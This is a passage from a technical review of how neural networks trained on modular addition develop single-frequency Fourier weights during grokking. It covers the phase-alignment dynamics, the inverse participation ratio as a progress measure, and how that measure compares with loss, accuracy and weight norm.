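According to the equations for α and β, a wave grows while its misalignment is below 90 degrees, and it grows faster the larger it already is. Above 90 degrees, cos D is negative, so the wave shrinks at first. Under the equation for D, the input and output phases move towards each other, and they move faster when the amplitudes are large. Alignment and growth therefore speed each other up. A misalignment of exactly 180 degrees would also stay constant, but any small deviation from it grows.

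Alignment happens early. He et al. show that α²β sin D stays constant during this stage. If α and β start out equal, then by the time β has doubled, α²β has grown 14-fold and sin D has fallen to 1/14 of its starting value. This reduces an initial misalignment of 30 degrees to about 2 degrees.

All frequencies in a neuron grow side by side. He and colleagues show that if they all start with the same amplitude κ and random phases, the one with the smallest initial misalignment stays ahead throughout. It reaches any chosen degree of dominance within a time of order log p/(pκ), with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. In their simulations with unequal amplitudes, a larger starting amplitude also helped a frequency win.

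The initial advantage is usually small. For p = 97, a neuron has 48 misalignments distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 180 degrees. The smallest is 3.7 degrees on average and the next smallest is 7.3 degrees, so the two corresponding waves initially grow at almost the same rate.

### A worked example

A simple case shows how a small lead turns into dominance. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are already aligned, so that D = 0, and that each has α² = 2β². The equations preserve this relation, and the one for β becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². Its solution is

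β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 2pβ₀t)

The reciprocal 1/β falls at the constant rate 2p for both frequencies, so the difference between their reciprocals never changes. If the leader starts at 1.1 and the other frequency at 1.0, in any small unit, that difference is 1/1.0 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091. In the formula, the leader becomes infinite at t = 1/(2pβ₀), and the table gives the time as a percentage of that limit.

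| Leader's growth | Time | Leader's β | Other β | Ratio | IPR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Twofold | 50% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Tenfold | 90% | 11 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Hundredfold | 99% | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.98 |

The IPR here counts each frequency once, combining its sine and cosine parts. If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, it is twice as large by the time it has grown tenfold, and eleven times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The IPR hardly changes during the first half of the period, and most of its rise comes in the last tenth.

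Real weights don't become infinite. Once the scores are no longer small, the network's probabilities move away from 1/p and the equations stop applying. The smaller the starting weights, the more a wave can grow before this happens, and the equations hold throughout a hundredfold increase only if the weights start very small.

This argument does not depend on held-out examples. Neurons also concentrated on single frequencies in the networks that He and colleagues trained on the complete addition table, which left no unseen examples to generalise to. A rising IPR is therefore a normal result of learning modular addition by gradient descent, with or without grokking.

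### How far the proofs reach

The result on the winning frequency assumes equal starting amplitudes, which ordinary random weights don't have. A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), removes this assumption. It gives each neuron two input lists, fixes the length of every list, and trains only the directions. It proves that, for almost every random start, the small-weight dynamics leave each neuron with a single frequency and aligned phases. The proof shows that all other resting points are unstable or have zero probability of attracting the weights. It also covers other finite groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. For modular addition, the initially dominant frequency wins and its rivals shrink exponentially fast.

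Both papers rely on the squared activation. In the earlier one, He et al. note that this activation often trains badly in practice, because the few neurons with the best initial alignment grow so fast that the rest hardly develop. ReLU networks don't have this problem, but the general claim that a neuron must end up with one frequency is false for them. Memana (2026) studied this claim in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, using a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete table without weight decay.

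Memana's counterexample starts from a neuron that responds only to the cell a = 0, b = 0 and has a negative output weight for the correct answer there. Its response makes the answer worse, so training lowers its input weights until it stops responding. A ReLU neuron that never responds receives no updates, so its weights freeze. Each of its lists is then constant except for one entry, so its power, excluding the constant term, is spread equally over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. In a second construction, the neuron keeps responding to that cell and memorises it with ever larger weights, again with equal power at every frequency. For p = 97, the IPR of either neuron is 1/48, the lowest possible value when the constant term is excluded.

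Both outcomes have a positive probability under random starting weights, which is enough to refute the claim, but they are probably rare in practice. With p = 97, a random neuron responds to about half of the 9,409 cells, whereas Memana's starts require a neuron that responds to only one. A single neuron also can't learn the table, so the example doesn't show that a wide ReLU network fails to become periodic.

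The full-table assumption matters more for grokking, since a run with a held-out test set always violates it. When cells are missing, waves of different frequencies no longer average out exactly, so the frequencies influence each other. Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the updates, and the part of their variance bound that comes from missing cells is proportional to (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the share of the table used for training. This factor is 0 for the full table. Wang and colleagues used 80% of the table, where the factor is 0.25, and found that their simplified updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Many grokking experiments use about 30%, where the factor is about 2.3.

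### Why many frequencies appear across the network

If each neuron settles on one frequency, the network depends on different neurons settling on different frequencies, because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. For p = 23, the cosine for one frequency is 1 at the correct answer and 0.96 at the two closest wrong answers. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the cosines for several frequencies widens the gap.

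He and colleagues tested ideal cosine neurons, keeping the number of neurons and the weight sizes fixed. The loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight.

Training produces this variety without any coordination between neurons, because each neuron's surviving frequency depends on its own random starting phases. In the follow-up, He and colleagues prove that the surviving frequency is equally likely to be any of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies if the starting directions are uniformly random, and that its phase is also uniformly random. Gromov's solution requires these random phases for its unwanted terms to cancel.

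If 128 neurons each pick one of 48 frequencies at random, about 45 of the frequencies should be used. Mehendale and Chopra also counted about 45 in their two-layer networks, though the agreement could be partly luck, because their count depends on a 99% cut-off.

### Why one frequency is the most efficient choice

The sum Σ αₖ² βₖ cos Dₖ also explains why mixing frequencies is wasteful. Suppose a neuron's waves are all aligned and its input and output lists have the same power shares sₖ. Both amplitudes at frequency k are then proportional to the square root of sₖ, and for a given total weight size the sum is proportional to

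Σ sₖ^(3/2)

The sum Σ sₖ^(3/2) equals 1 for a neuron with a single frequency and 1/√m for a neuron that divides its power equally among m frequencies. With two frequencies, the neuron therefore gets only 71% of the effect from the same total weight. The IPR, Σ sₖ², differs only in the exponent, and Gromov's general IPR formula gives Σ sₖ^(3/2) with r = 3/2 instead of the usual r = 2. The IPR thus comes close to measuring how efficiently an aligned neuron uses its weights.

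Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of efficiency for the whole network, three years before the work on dynamics. They define a network's margin as the smallest gap between the correct answer's score and the best wrong score, over all cells of the table. Enlarging all the weights enlarges the margin, so they compare networks with the same total weight size. For a squared network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron's two input lists and its output list contain the same single frequency, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. With p = 97, the theorem requires at least 384 neurons.

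An earlier result by Wei and colleagues connects the maximum margin to training. When the loss includes a penalty on weight size, the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks toward zero. Weights without Fourier sparsity can fit the table, but their margin is smaller, so they would not be the best solution in this limit.

The theorem has three important restrictions. It describes the best solution rather than how training reaches it, so it doesn't predict when neurons become periodic. It assumes that the training data is the complete table. It also measures weight size in an unusual way, by summing the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas weight decay corresponds to summing the squares. Cubes suit a network in which doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, because making one neuron larger and the others smaller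 then gives no advantage.

Experiments suggest that the last restriction isn't necessary for neurons to settle on single frequencies. When Morwani et al. trained a ReLU network to add modulo 71 with an ordinary squared penalty, its neurons also ended up with single frequencies. He et al. connect the two lines of theory by showing that, while weights are small, lowering the usual loss is the same as raising the average margin. Early training therefore moves towards the solutions that Morwani et al. found to be optimal.

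### Why the waves are Fourier waves

He et al. begin by rewriting the weights as a sum of cosines, so they assume cosines are the right building blocks. Wang et al. instead derive the building blocks from the training data.

For a fixed number a, the answer in the complete addition table is always b shifted by a places around the circle. In the small-weight stage, training changes the input weight u[a] at a rate that depends mainly on the average of v[b] · w[b + a] over all b, which compares the second input list, v, with a shifted copy of the output list, w. The data therefore affect the early updates only through p shifts, one for each value of a.

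The cosines in the weights follow from the addition rule in the data. If shifting a list by one place multiplies it by a constant ω, each entry is ω times the one before it. The list must return to its start after p places, so ωᵖ = 1. The only such lists are the complex waves whose real and imaginary parts are the cosines and sines of the discrete Fourier transform. Writing the weights in terms of these waves separates the equations into one small system per frequency.

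Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations on a small network with p = 7, 50 neurons and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They ran the equations and trained the network from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. With p = 7 there are only three frequencies, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The test supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how well the equations would identify the dominant frequency among 48.

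Their method also gives the right transform for other tasks. The XOR operation compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR, the lists that keep their form are the Hadamard basis rather than cosines, and their entries are all +1 or −1 up to a common factor. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR with 64 numbers, its growing neurons concentrated on single Hadamard lists. An IPR for XOR would need to use these lists in place of frequencies, and they can be derived from the shift argument before training.

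### Harmonics in ReLU networks

ReLU networks also learn nearly periodic weights, even though the theory uses a squared activation. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and in a network with balanced phases the ½x parts cancel. The remaining ½|x| shares an important symmetry with x², since both have the same value for x and −x.

He et al. tested this by training a network with ReLU and then replacing the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to about 4%, chance level for p = 23, with x or x³. Wang et al. found a similar division when they trained separate networks with different activations. Networks with x² or ReLU generalised well under suitable weight decay, while those with tanh, which changes sign with its input, generalised very poorly.

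The difference between |x| and x² shows up in the finer structure of the weights. Consider how strongly a neuron with pure cosine inputs responds, on average, to all pairs a, b that add up to c. With the squared activation, this average depends on c through

cos²(πkc/p + φᵤ) = ½ + ½ cos(2πkc/p + 2φᵤ)

which is a constant plus a single wave of frequency k. Training therefore adds only frequency k to the output list. With ReLU, the average depends on c through |cos(πkc/p + φᵤ)|, a row of arches with sharp corners between them. Such a curve also contains waves at 2k, 3k and higher multiples of k, known as harmonics, and training adds these to the weights too.

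For large p, He and colleagues find that the update at r times the base frequency is smaller than the update at the base frequency by a factor of order 1/r². In the output list, their formula gives 20% at 2k and about 9% at 3k. Input lists receive power only at odd multiples. (The paper's formal statement assigns the odd multiples to the output list, but its proof and measurements both place them in the input list.)

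An output list with exactly these proportions would have an IPR of about 0.91 instead of 1, with each frequency counted once. Harmonics may look like unrelated noise in a plot of the spectrum because frequencies wrap around at p. For p = 23 and a base frequency of 9, the second harmonic appears at frequency 5 and the third at frequency 4.

### The role of weight decay

None of the proofs by He and colleagues includes weight decay or a held-out test set. To explain grokking, they interpret a ReLU run with p = 23, strong weight decay and 75% of the table as training data. At the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, the neurons were already partly concentrated on single frequencies but still had considerable power at others. He and colleagues call this a perturbed Fourier solution and attribute it to the cells missing from the training data. In their account, lowering the loss then enlarged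 the dominant waves while weight decay removed the rest. From about step 10,000, the loss was so low that weight decay became the main force and slowly removed what was left. They base this account on plots of the weights, the weights' overall size and the measured IPR.

Weight decay alone leaves the power shares unchanged, so it can remove some waves and keep others only in combination with the gradient of the loss. Gradient updates offset the decay of waves that lower the loss, while waves that don't contribute keep shrinking. This explanation is plausible, but one interpreted run can't establish how much of the change in the spectrum weight decay causes.

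In Wang and colleagues' small-weight equations, weight decay instead sets a threshold for growth. In the worked example with two aligned frequencies, weight decay of strength λ changes the equation to dβ/dt = 2pβ² − λβ. A wave grows only if its β starts above λ/(2p), and below that it shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues derive a general version of this threshold. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had strongly concentrated spectra.

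Their solution also implies that weight decay delays concentration at this stage. With weight decay, a neuron's power shares at any moment are the same as they would have been at an earlier moment without it, so weight decay doesn't change the order of the frequencies. If weight decay does prune the weaker frequencies, as He and colleagues believe, it must do so later in training, when the weights are large enough for the updates to depend on how well the network already fits its examples.

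## Observed training runs: how the inverse participation ratio moves

The theory predicts that the IPR rises slowly at first and then quickly when a network learns modular addition by gradient descent. It doesn't predict when the rise comes relative to grokking. Four papers plot the mean IPR alongside the test accuracy of the same run. The IPR rose in all four, but the timing differed. Much of the increase came after test accuracy had reached 100% in Gromov's run, but while the network was still memorising in the run of He and colleagues.

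### Four regimes in Gromov's run

Gromov used squared-error loss, which compares the network's p scores with a target list that has a 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else. He trained the network with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts each weight's step size and shrinks the weights in a separate step (weight decay).

Gromov distinguishes four regimes. Early in training, the IPR grew slowly and steadily. Its growth then sped up, coinciding with grokking. Once test accuracy had reached 100%, the IPR grew at a fast, steady rate. Finally, it levelled off somewhat below its value for the exact cosine solution.

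The slow early growth can be consistent with Gromov's other observation, that no periodic structure forms while the network overfits its training examples, because a small rise in the IPR isn't visible in a plot of the weights. For example, with p = 97 and each frequency counted once, the largest power share in a neuron with random weights is typically 9%. If that share grew to 20%, the IPR would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.07, but the weights would still look like noise.

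A bend in any IPR curve is, by itself, weak evidence of a sudden change in the weights. It is more informative that this bend coincides with the jump in test accuracy. Both curves rise together because the dominant waves, which carry the signal for the correct answer, are growing.

The IPR goes on rising after accuracy is perfect because accuracy requires only that the correct answer have the highest score, and a network can achieve this with fairly impure waves. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 480 neurons with aligned phases, each weight list has only 70% of its power at the neuron's own frequency, with the rest scattered at random. The useful term is a product of three amplitudes, so it is multiplied by 0.7^(3/2) and falls from 240 to about 140. All the other terms together typically contribute about 25 in either direction. The correct answer would still have the highest score in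 more than 99% of the cells, but the mean IPR would be about 0.49, half its final value. On this estimate, the second half of the IPR's rise comes when accuracy is already nearly perfect.

Gromov attributes the final gap below the dashed line to noise remaining in the weights, and reports that more training and more data narrow it. The gap gives a rough idea of how much noise is left. For example, if the IPR levelled off at 80% of the exact solution's value, a typical neuron would have about 89% of its power at its main frequency, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89.

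### Steady rises on three tasks

Doshi and colleagues trained a similar network of 500 neurons on half of the addition table for p = 97, for only 2,000 steps, each using all the training examples. Test accuracy jumped long after the network had fitted those examples, while the mean IPR increased monotonically.

Weight decay was very strong in this run. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (0.01 here) and the weight decay (5), which gives 0.95. A weight that gets no gradient from the loss therefore halves about every 14 steps and falls below 1% of its size within 100. The random starting weights should have disappeared early in the run. Any power left at a neuron's minor frequencies after that probably helped the network fit its training examples. The later part of the IPR's rise would then mostly reflect a change in what the network had learned,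 from a solution that needs many frequencies to one that needs few, rather than the slow fading of the random starting weights.

The whole histogram of per-neuron values moved upwards, so a small group of very periodic neurons can't have caused the rise in the mean. But Doshi and colleagues show only one histogram from before grokking and one from after, so we can't tell whether the neurons became periodic together or one after another. The mean would have risen smoothly even if half the neurons had finished becoming periodic before the others started. Histograms from the middle of the transition would show which happened.

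*Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends the result to sums of four numbers modulo 11. The network had 5,000 neurons that raise their input to the fourth power, and it trained on half of the 11⁴ = 14,641 possible inputs. It grokked, and the mean IPR again rose monotonically. This curve is harder to read than the one for p = 97 because, with such a small modulus, random weights already have an IPR of about 0.30. The IPR can therefore rise only about threefold, compared with 25-fold for p = 97.

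The same paper reports that the inverse participation ratio also rises monotonically for multiplication modulo 97 in a network of 500 neurons, with the numbers listed by exponent, so the steady increase isn't specific to addition.

In all three runs, the IPR was already rising while test accuracy was still flat, as a progress measure should. This alone doesn't show that the IPR tracks progress toward grokking, because any quantity that rises throughout training would show the same pattern, even if it were unrelated to grokking.

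### Memorisation and two stages of generalisation

The most detailed account of a single run comes from He and colleagues. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 2. The training set was 75% of the addition table, or about 397 of its 529 cells, which left 132 for testing. The loss was cross-entropy, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct answer.

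In He and colleagues' account, the run has one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation. The approximate boundaries and accuracies below come from their online explainer.

| Stage | Steps | Test accuracy at the end | Mean IPR | Phase misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | About 70% | Rises markedly | Falls until phases are roughly aligned |
| First generalisation stage | 2,200 to 10,000 | About 95% | Keeps rising | Keeps falling |
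| Second generalisation stage | After 10,000 | Approaches 100% | Rises further during a slow clean-up | Keeps falling |

He et al. plot the IPR but give no numerical values. In their sine and cosine basis, the average IPR for p = 23 can rise only about sixfold, from 0.12 for random weights to 0.75 for pure cosines.

**Memorisation.** The network reached a test accuracy of 70% in this stage without generalising. Each neuron has a single input list for both numbers, so the network always gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. If it has memorised 3 + 7, it also gets 7 + 3 right. With a random 75% of the cells in the training set, about 72% of the test cells have their mirror image there, which matches the observed accuracy. At the end of this stage, the network got all of these right and none of the test cells whose mirror images were also missing from the training set.

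The order in which the network memorised its examples explains an odd dip in test accuracy. He et al. call a training pair common if both (a, b) and (b, a) are in the training set, and rare if only one is. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the network learned the common pairs, while its accuracy on the rare ones fell to zero. A likely reason is that both examples in a common pair push the weights in the same direction, so the pair counts twice in the loss. Test accuracy also fell, from about 5% to zero, because the test set contains no examples from common pairs. When the network later memorised the rare pairs, it also got their mirror images in the test set right, which raised test accuracy to about 70%.

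During the first 2,200 steps, the IPR and test accuracy both rose, but accuracy on really new questions stayed at zero. Someone who compared only the IPR and test accuracy might wrongly conclude that periodic weights were already helping the network to generalise.

The neurons had nevertheless made real progress towards single frequencies, since by step 2,200 they had reached the perturbed Fourier solution described earlier.

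**First generalisation stage.** Between about step 2,200 and step 10,000, test loss dropped sharply and test accuracy climbed to about 95%.

The strength of the weight decay is consistent with He and colleagues' explanation that it removed the weaker waves during this stage. It multiplied every weight by 0.9998 at each step, so a wave that the loss did nothing to maintain would have halved in amplitude about every 3,500 steps. Such a wave would still have had 41% of its original power by step 2,200, but less than 2% by step 10,000. Weight decay was therefore too slow to remove most of the unwanted power during memorisation, but it had time to do so during the next stage. The early rise in the IPR probably came mainly from the growth of the winning waves, and the later rise also from the loss of the weaker ones.

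The second generalisation stage began after the turning point near step 10,000, when weight decay became the main force. The overall size of the weights began to shrink, and test accuracy rose slowly from about 95% towards 100%.

These last percentage points depend on very few test cells. Only about 37 of the 132 test cells had no mirror image in the training set, and because the network treats a + b and b + a alike, they amount to about 22 different sums. At 95% test accuracy, 6 or 7 cells were wrong. If all the errors were among those 37 cells, the network had about four fifths of them right at the turning point.

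### Phase alignment in the same setting

To track phase alignment, He and colleagues plotted the average of |sin D| over all neurons, where D is the phase misalignment at each neuron's dominant frequency. The average is 0.64 for random phases and 0 for perfect alignment. The phases were roughly aligned by the end of memorisation, and the misalignment kept falling afterwards.

Liu's (2026) blog post *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition* examined a run with the same modulus, width, activation and weight decay. Using 251 copies of the network, saved every 200 steps, Liu computed the average of cos D, giving stronger waves more weight. This score is 1 when all the important waves are aligned. It was close to 1 well before step 10,400, when test accuracy first reached 95%. The theory of small weights would suggest such early alignment. In this setting, alignment therefore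 can't explain why the network needed thousands more steps to generalise.

Liu also tried combining the phases of all the neurons at each frequency into a single phase for the whole network, but this gave misleading results. A working network needs phases that are spread around the circle, so they almost cancel when combined, and the small remainder points in a nearly arbitrary direction. Over the whole run, the resulting score's correlation with test accuracy was −0.21, compared with 0.42 for the score computed neuron by neuron.

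### Why the timing differs

Gromov's network became much more periodic after it had generalised, whereas He and colleagues' network did so before. The runs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one would expect some of the differences to produce this pattern.

The most important difference may be how much of the task each network's training data covered. He and colleagues' network treats a + b and b + a as the same input, so for p = 23 it has only 276 different sums to learn. A random 75% of the cells covers about 254 of them, or 92%. This is close to training on the complete table, where periodic weights appear without grokking. Gromov's network has separate inputs for the two numbers and must learn the two orders separately. In a related run under plain gradient descent, Gromov trained it on 49% of the table. With so much of the table missing, the frequencies within a neuron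 interfere with each other far more, which could delay the concentration.

With a smaller modulus, a neuron also starts training much closer to having a dominant frequency. When p = 23, a neuron has 11 frequencies, and the strongest typically holds about 27% of the power in a random weight list. When p = 97, that share is about 9%.

Part of the disagreement comes from how one dates generalisation when timing the rise in the IPR. In Gromov's run, test accuracy jumped quickly to 100%, so everything that followed counts as coming after generalisation. In He and colleagues' run, test accuracy took about 8,000 steps to climb from 70% to 95% and longer to approach 100%, and the IPR kept rising throughout. Almost all of the IPR's increase came before generalisation if one dates it from the end of this climb, but a considerable part came during or after generalisation if one dates its start from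 the first new sums that the network got right.

The runs also differ in loss function, activation and starting weights. Only the average from He and colleagues includes the output lists, which may become periodic at a different time from the input lists.

A few more runs could distinguish between these explanations. Giving He and colleagues' network two input lists, with everything else unchanged, would lower its coverage from 92% of the different sums to 75%. If coverage is the cause, the IPR should then rise later relative to test accuracy. Plotting the two layers separately would show how much of the difference comes from the averaging.

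### Single runs and missing controls

Each of these IPR curves follows one training run, which may not be typical. The timing, at least, seems to vary little for the kind of network that Gromov used. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 such networks from different random starts, and their grokking onsets, measured at 95% test accuracy, had a mean of 12,633 steps and a standard deviation of only 297. The onsets of their transformers differed more than threefold. A single curve could therefore be a fair guide to the timing in a two-layer network with squared activation but a poor one for a transformer.

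Both the IPR and test accuracy rise over training, and any two rising curves are correlated even if they are unrelated. Repeating the runs would not solve this problem. The papers that plot the IPR compare the curves by eye, but Liu addressed the problem for the phase-alignment score. After discarding all checkpoints from before step 2,200, when training accuracy levelled off, Liu found a correlation of 0.94 between the score and test accuracy. Shuffling the remaining data in blocks gave correlations that averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a shared short-term drift is unlikely to explain the result. Liu still warns that the result comes from one observational time series.

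The most useful comparison would be with a network that fits its training examples but never generalises. If its IPR stayed low, the rise in the other runs would be linked to generalisation. If its IPR also rose, a rise would show only that a network was training. Gromov describes such failures, which occur when the training set is too small. The training loss levels off while the test loss stays near its peak, but the IPR curve he presents comes from a network that grokked.

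*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also includes failed runs. A network trained on (2a + 3b)⁴ modulo 97 reached 100% test accuracy, whereas one trained on (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² reached only 3.9%, although both fitted their training examples perfectly. The paper reports the losses and accuracies of these networks but not their IPR. Even with IPR values, the failed runs would be hard to use as controls, because nobody knows which ordering of the weights, if any, should make them periodic for the second formula. A low IPR could therefore mean only that the wrong transform was used.

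Addition is a cleaner control because the right transform is known and changing the amount of data or the weight decay can prevent generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra ran such controls and found that the IPR also rose in every network that never grokked.

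## Comparison with loss, accuracy, weight norm and circuit-based losses

Because the IPR also rises in networks that never grok, its value as a progress measure depends partly on whether other measures do better. Researchers have tracked loss, accuracy, weight norm, losses computed from selected frequencies, and the effective rank of the weight matrices. Some of these require labelled test examples, and others require knowing in advance which frequencies the trained network will use.

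### Runs that separate memorising from grokking

Mehendale and Chopra recorded most of these measures on the same networks, including some that failed to generalise. They trained 15 two-layer networks on 35% of the addition table for 100,000 steps, with squared-error loss and a weak weight decay of 0.01. They also trained 30 transformers with cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 1.0. They used the first 15 transformers to decide how to time the fall in effective rank and then trained the other 15, so the later runs are a fair test of that measure.

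Seven transformers serve as controls because they memorised their training examples and never grokked. One is the failed run among the 30, and the other six were trained with a weaker weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. For the two-layer design, the controls are five networks trained on shuffled answers, so they had no rule to learn.

The transformers are a better test of timing than the two-layer networks. The two-layer networks all memorised at about the same step and grokked at about the same later step, so a measure that changes at step 13,000 in all of them could be linked to either event. The transformers memorised almost immediately but grokked at widely different times, so a measure linked to generalisation should change at a different time in each run.

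### Training loss and training accuracy

Training accuracy takes no extra work to record, but it stops being informative once it reaches 100%. The seven transformers that never grokked memorised their training examples as early as the others. Even the two-layer networks trained on shuffled answers reached 90% training accuracy, at about step 7,300.

Training loss can keep falling after training accuracy is perfect, so it is slightly more informative than accuracy. In Gromov's runs that grokked, it began to fall slightly faster as the periodic weights formed. Gromov attributes this to the network reaching a point where it can reduce training loss further only by learning the right features. The change is small and coincides with grokking, so it gives little warning.

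### Test loss and test accuracy

Test loss measures generalisation directly, but it often rises before it falls. The rise looks the same in Gromov's failed runs as in those that grokked, so test loss distinguishes them only when it starts to fall, and by then generalisation has begun.

A rising test loss mostly reflects growing confidence in wrong answers. Under cross-entropy, a network that gives all 97 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.57. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01%, its loss is 9.2. Under squared error, a network that outputs only zeros has a total error of 1 per example, because the target for the correct answer is 1. A memorising network adds to this error by giving unseen examples large, meaningless scores. The dominant waves in the network's weights may be growing while the test loss rises.

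Test accuracy depends only on which score is largest, so it can stay the same while the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score changes. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer networks, which use squared-error loss, the ideal margin is 1.

| Step | Test accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 |
| 12,500 | 96% | 0.105 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 0.599 |
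| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 |

At step 11,000, the networks already got two thirds of the test examples right, but their median margin was only 2.5% of the ideal. Nearly all of the margin's growth came later, much of it after accuracy could no longer rise. Grokking therefore looks sudden partly because it is measured by accuracy.

Other measures that rely on accuracy share this weakness. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many of the 128 leading directions of the first layer a network needs to keep 99% of its test accuracy. The count fell from about 110 at step 12,500 to 65 at step 20,000. When they instead required the scores to stay within 10% of their original values, the count was about 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. The first count fell because larger margins let the networks lose more directions before any prediction changed, not because the solution had become simpler.

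A network can also reach high test accuracy with an incomplete solution. Gromov trained a network on 73% of the table for a² + b² + ab modulo 97, and it reached about 97% test accuracy. Its test loss stayed far above its training loss, whereas for addition this gap disappears over time. Gromov concluded that the network had not learned all the right features.

Low but non-zero accuracy can also mislead. In the first experiment of *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before grokking. The paper describes this as near chance, but chance is about 1% for 97 answers. The network adds the embeddings of its two numbers, so it gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. With 20% of the table used for training, 19.8% of the test examples have their mirror image in the training set. The network probably got these right by memorising, as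 the network of He and colleagues did with a larger training set. With a 10% accuracy threshold for the onset of generalisation, this network would seem to generalise while it was still memorising.

### Weight norm

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Computing it requires no test examples or knowledge of the solution. Its use as a progress measure assumes that memorising requires larger weights than the general rule does. If so, weight decay should gradually move a network from memorising to the general rule, and the norm should fall as the network generalises.

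Nanda and colleagues observed this pattern, but it doesn't hold in general.

| Network | Weight decay | Norm around generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues | 1.0 | Falls, most sharply when test loss drops |
| Six networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Varies | Falls to a low plateau |
| Two-layer network of Gromov | None | Starts to grow at the onset |
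| Two-layer network of He and colleagues | 2.0 | Grows until about step 10,000, then shrinks |
| Two-layer networks of Mehendale and Chopra | 0.01 | Has grown several-fold by step 20,000 and keeps growing |

The starting weights explain part of the difference. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer networks, the initial scores are typically about 0.002, while the target for the correct answer is 1. Doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by eight, so the weights must become several times larger before the network can fit anything. The first-layer norm grows from about 158 at the start to 731 by step 20,000 and 1,059 by step 100,000. The networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* start with large weights instead, and their average weight size shrinks by a factor of five to ten before they grok.

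In the network of He and colleagues, the weight norm grew throughout memorisation and the first generalisation stage despite strong weight decay, so most of the generalisation happened while the norm was rising.

#### An optimiser setting that reverses the direction

The weight norm can rise or fall in the same network depending on ε, an AdamW setting unrelated to the task. AdamW divides each weight's update by an estimate of that weight's typical gradient plus ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After generalisation, the gradients in Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer networks are so small that ε exceeds the estimate for most weights. The update for those weights is then roughly the gradient divided by ε, so a smaller ε means larger steps.

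They continued three of these networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of ε. The first-layer norm started at 726. It rose to 1,040 with the usual value of 10⁻⁸ and to 1,582 with 10⁻⁹, but fell to 658 with 10⁻⁶. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every case.

Weight decay also changed the norm much more than it changed the timing of grokking. Increasing weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered the first-layer norm at the end of training from 1,252 to 748 and moved the mean onset of grokking from step 12,700 to step 13,400.

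#### Evidence for a norm threshold

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* presents the best case for the weight norm. It follows six networks of different designs and records their root-mean-square weight, which is the norm adjusted for the number of weights. Five of the networks have a width of 512, and they reached 99% test accuracy at similar values:

| Network | Delay after memorising, in steps | Root-mean-square weight at grokking |
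|---|---|---|
| GELU, weaker weight decay | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| GELU, stronger weight decay | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| ReLU, weaker weight decay | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, weight decay 1.0 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, weight decay 5.0 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

The delays differ by a factor of 15, while the weights at grokking differ by a factor of 1.6. The paper concludes that networks of a given width generalise once their norm falls below a characteristic threshold, and that the activation function affects only how quickly they reach it.

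Networks could grok at similar norms even without a norm threshold. In all six runs, the norm fell quickly and then approached a plateau, and grokking came near the bottom of the fall. A network that spends most of its training close to a plateau will have about the same norm whenever it groks. The two transformers fit this explanation, because a true threshold should not depend on weight decay, yet the transformer with stronger weight decay grokked at a much lower norm.

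The comparison also includes no networks that failed to grok. If such networks also settle at 0.022, reaching that value does not predict grokking. Each design was run only once and measured every 2,000 steps. The sixth network, which has width 256, grokked at 0.0695, about three times the average of the others, so one would need to know the threshold for each width beforehand.

#### Grokking without a falling norm

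Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, tested whether grokking needs weight decay or only some pressure towards a suitable solution. They trained a ReLU network on 40% of the addition table for p = 97. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the weights' absolute values or the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices. Both penalties produced grokking. The ordinary weight norm increased under the absolute-value penalty, even as the network generalised.

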